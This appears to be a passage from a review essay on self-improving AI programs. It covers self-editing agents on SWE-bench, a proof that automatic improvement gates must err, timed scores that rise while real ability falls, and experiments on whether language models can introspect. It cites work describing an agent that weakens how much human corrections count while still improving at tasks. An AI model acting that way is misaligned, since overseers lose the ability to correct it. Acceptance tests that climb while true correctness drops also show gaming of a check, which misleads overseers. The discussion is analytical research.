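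Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with about 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for those failures and 11.6% for the agent's other failures. This difference of 3.3 percentage points is compatible with chance, and the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points. The machine's design may explain the result. The model that reads the failure is instructed to propose a general change, and the agent that makes the edit is never shown the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the editing tool change a range of lines.

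A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. Rong He simulated the machine with edits that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones, and applied the same selection. The median best score in the simulations was 51%, and the real machine reached 50%. So selection among undirected changes is enough to produce the observed rise, although the simulation doesn't prove that this is what happened.

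The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is a rough test of the earlier proposal for a fixed program that rewrites another. It scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench than the self-editing version. But the best scores mostly fell between 37% and 65% in simulations of the self-editing version, and between 31% and 59% for the fixed editor. These ranges overlap so much that the gap could be luck. The two versions differed more clearly in how often an edit produced a working agent. Self-editing agents succeeded in 49% of attempts, and their rate rose during the run. The fixed editor succeeded in 33%, and its rate fell as the agents became less like it. This is a practical advantage of letting a program edit itself, but it is not evidence that the program understands its own failures.

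A language model can respond to a particular failure when shown it directly. In a controlled experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions after being shown a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. Fourteen of 27 revisions led the model to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But overall accuracy fell by 19 points on average, largely because the model often rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of its answers.

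In a second experiment, the model could not edit that line. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to repair a failure when shown that failure than when shown a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant.

The first experiment also included some deliberately bad instructions, such as one telling the model to write numbers as words, so it answered "five" when the test required "5". In 12 revisions prompted by such failures, the model never removed the effect of this instruction. In six of them, it wrote that it had failed to follow the instruction, although it had followed it exactly. The revision prompt asked the model to keep the answer-format rules, but when a small follow-up relaxed this requirement, still only one revision in 11 fixed the problem. The laboratory program that attributed the fault to its sensors had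 no hypothesis about its chip, whereas this model could read and change the faulty instruction but still looked for the fault elsewhere.

### What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

Suppose a gate decides automatically whether to replace an old program with a new one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. A computer has checked the proofs of the paper's main theorems.

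For any proposed gate, the proof constructs a new program that the gate judges incorrectly. Let the task be to output 1, and let the old program output 0, so any program that outputs 1 is an improvement. By Kleene's recursion theorem, the new program can have access to its own code. It runs the gate on the old program's code and its own. If the gate accepts the new program, the new program outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program no better than the old one. If the gate rejects it, the new program outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. The new program always produces an output because the gate always reaches a decision.

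Some obvious workarounds also fail. A gate that decides partly at random has more than a one-in-three chance of error on at least one pair of programs. No search program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Hiding the gate's code makes a program that defeats it harder to build, but such a program still exists. A gate that accepts only proven improvements can avoid false approvals, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, and they allow for good gates in restricted settings.

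The proof works the same way whether the gate checks its own successor or an unrelated program. Exempting a program's own code from ordinary checks would therefore not avoid the limit, just as it would not help with the Löbian obstacle.

A time limit on the tests blocks this proof. A gate that runs every candidate for up to a thousand steps takes more than a thousand steps, so a candidate that runs the gate exceeds the limit and fails. With a limited number of candidates, the gate can test them all and find any improvement in the timed score, although that score can rise while the program gets worse.

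Suppose a program solves all 10 tasks correctly but takes too long on each, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes one answer fast enough to count and breaks another that was correct but slow. After five updates, the timed score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen to 5. The gate accepts every update because each one raises the timed score, and nobody has tried to cheat. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which something similar happened in practice. Scores on the acceptance test rose while an outside measure of correctness fell.

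The laboratory program could get worse in the same way if it tested its updates only on cool mornings. If an update removed its memory checks, the program would run faster and still pass every test. It could choose better tests only if it modeled how heat affects its own hardware.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes another loss that tests of current performance can miss. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections could change its learning rule so that corrections count for less and less. It might keep getting better at its tasks while becoming harder to correct.

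### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Naturalistic reflection doesn't require an agent to have special access to itself. It could learn about its own reasoning from the same records an outsider would use. But special access would provide useful evidence, like an extra sensor, and several experiments have looked for such access in language models.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict facts about their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of the answer or whether it would favour a short-term gain. They also trained other models to make these predictions from the same records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. This advantage in self-prediction disappeared on harder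 tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

This suggests that a model has information about itself that its past behaviour doesn't give an observer. But a model may also predict itself well because it is more like itself than like GPT-4o. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to control for this similarity. They asked 21 models which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, so the study found no sign that models have special access to their own probabilities.

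In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) found the pattern of internal activity that represented a concept, such as bread, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might do this and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the most effective strength. It never reported an added concept in 100 trials without one.

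Lindsey's experiment is the closest of these to the hot chip case, because the model has to notice a disturbance to its own internal state. A detector this weak would be of limited use to the laboratory program. If the chance of a disturbance is 10%, getting no alarm lowers it only to about 8%. An alarm would be more informative, but how much more depends on the rate of false alarms. Seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of 3%, and at that rate an alarm would raise the chance of a disturbance to only 43%.

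The ability also depends heavily on the question. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% rate from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model did far worse when they asked it to pick the added concept from a list. Yet it could classify the strength of the added pattern into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. A program should therefore check how accurate its reports about itself are on each kind of question before relying on them.

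### The argument for a self-model

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that an AI needs a working model of itself to keep improving without human help. They start from John von Neumann's theory of machines that build other machines. He thought a machine above a certain level of complexity could build others as complex as itself, or more so, while machines below that level could build only simpler ones. His self-reproducing machine consisted of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of all three. The constructor built a new machine from the description, and the copier gave the new machine a copy of that description.

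For an AI, they replace the constructor with a simulator. The program runs its own source code in simulation for a limited time, evaluates the result and uses the evaluation to modify the code. It also has to compare its predictions about itself with what happens. They conjecture that, within their formal model, only a program with this structure can keep modifying itself recursively. They review the experimental evidence and conclude that present language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because the models lack full access to themselves.

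The Darwin machine seems to be a counterexample, since undirected changes and selection may account for its progress. Zhang and colleagues would reply that it depends on human-made tests and so doesn't improve on its own. But their program also needs a way to evaluate its simulations, and a self-model doesn't supply one. If the evaluation has a time limit, the program's score could rise while its real performance falls. The conjecture is about whether self-modification can continue, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees better performance.

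This kind of self-model would also leave out the hot chip. The program simulates its code on a virtual machine where every instruction works as specified, so the simulation would give the correct result even when the real calculation had gone wrong. The program could detect the mismatch, but to trace it to the chip, it would need a model of its hardware, which its source code doesn't contain.
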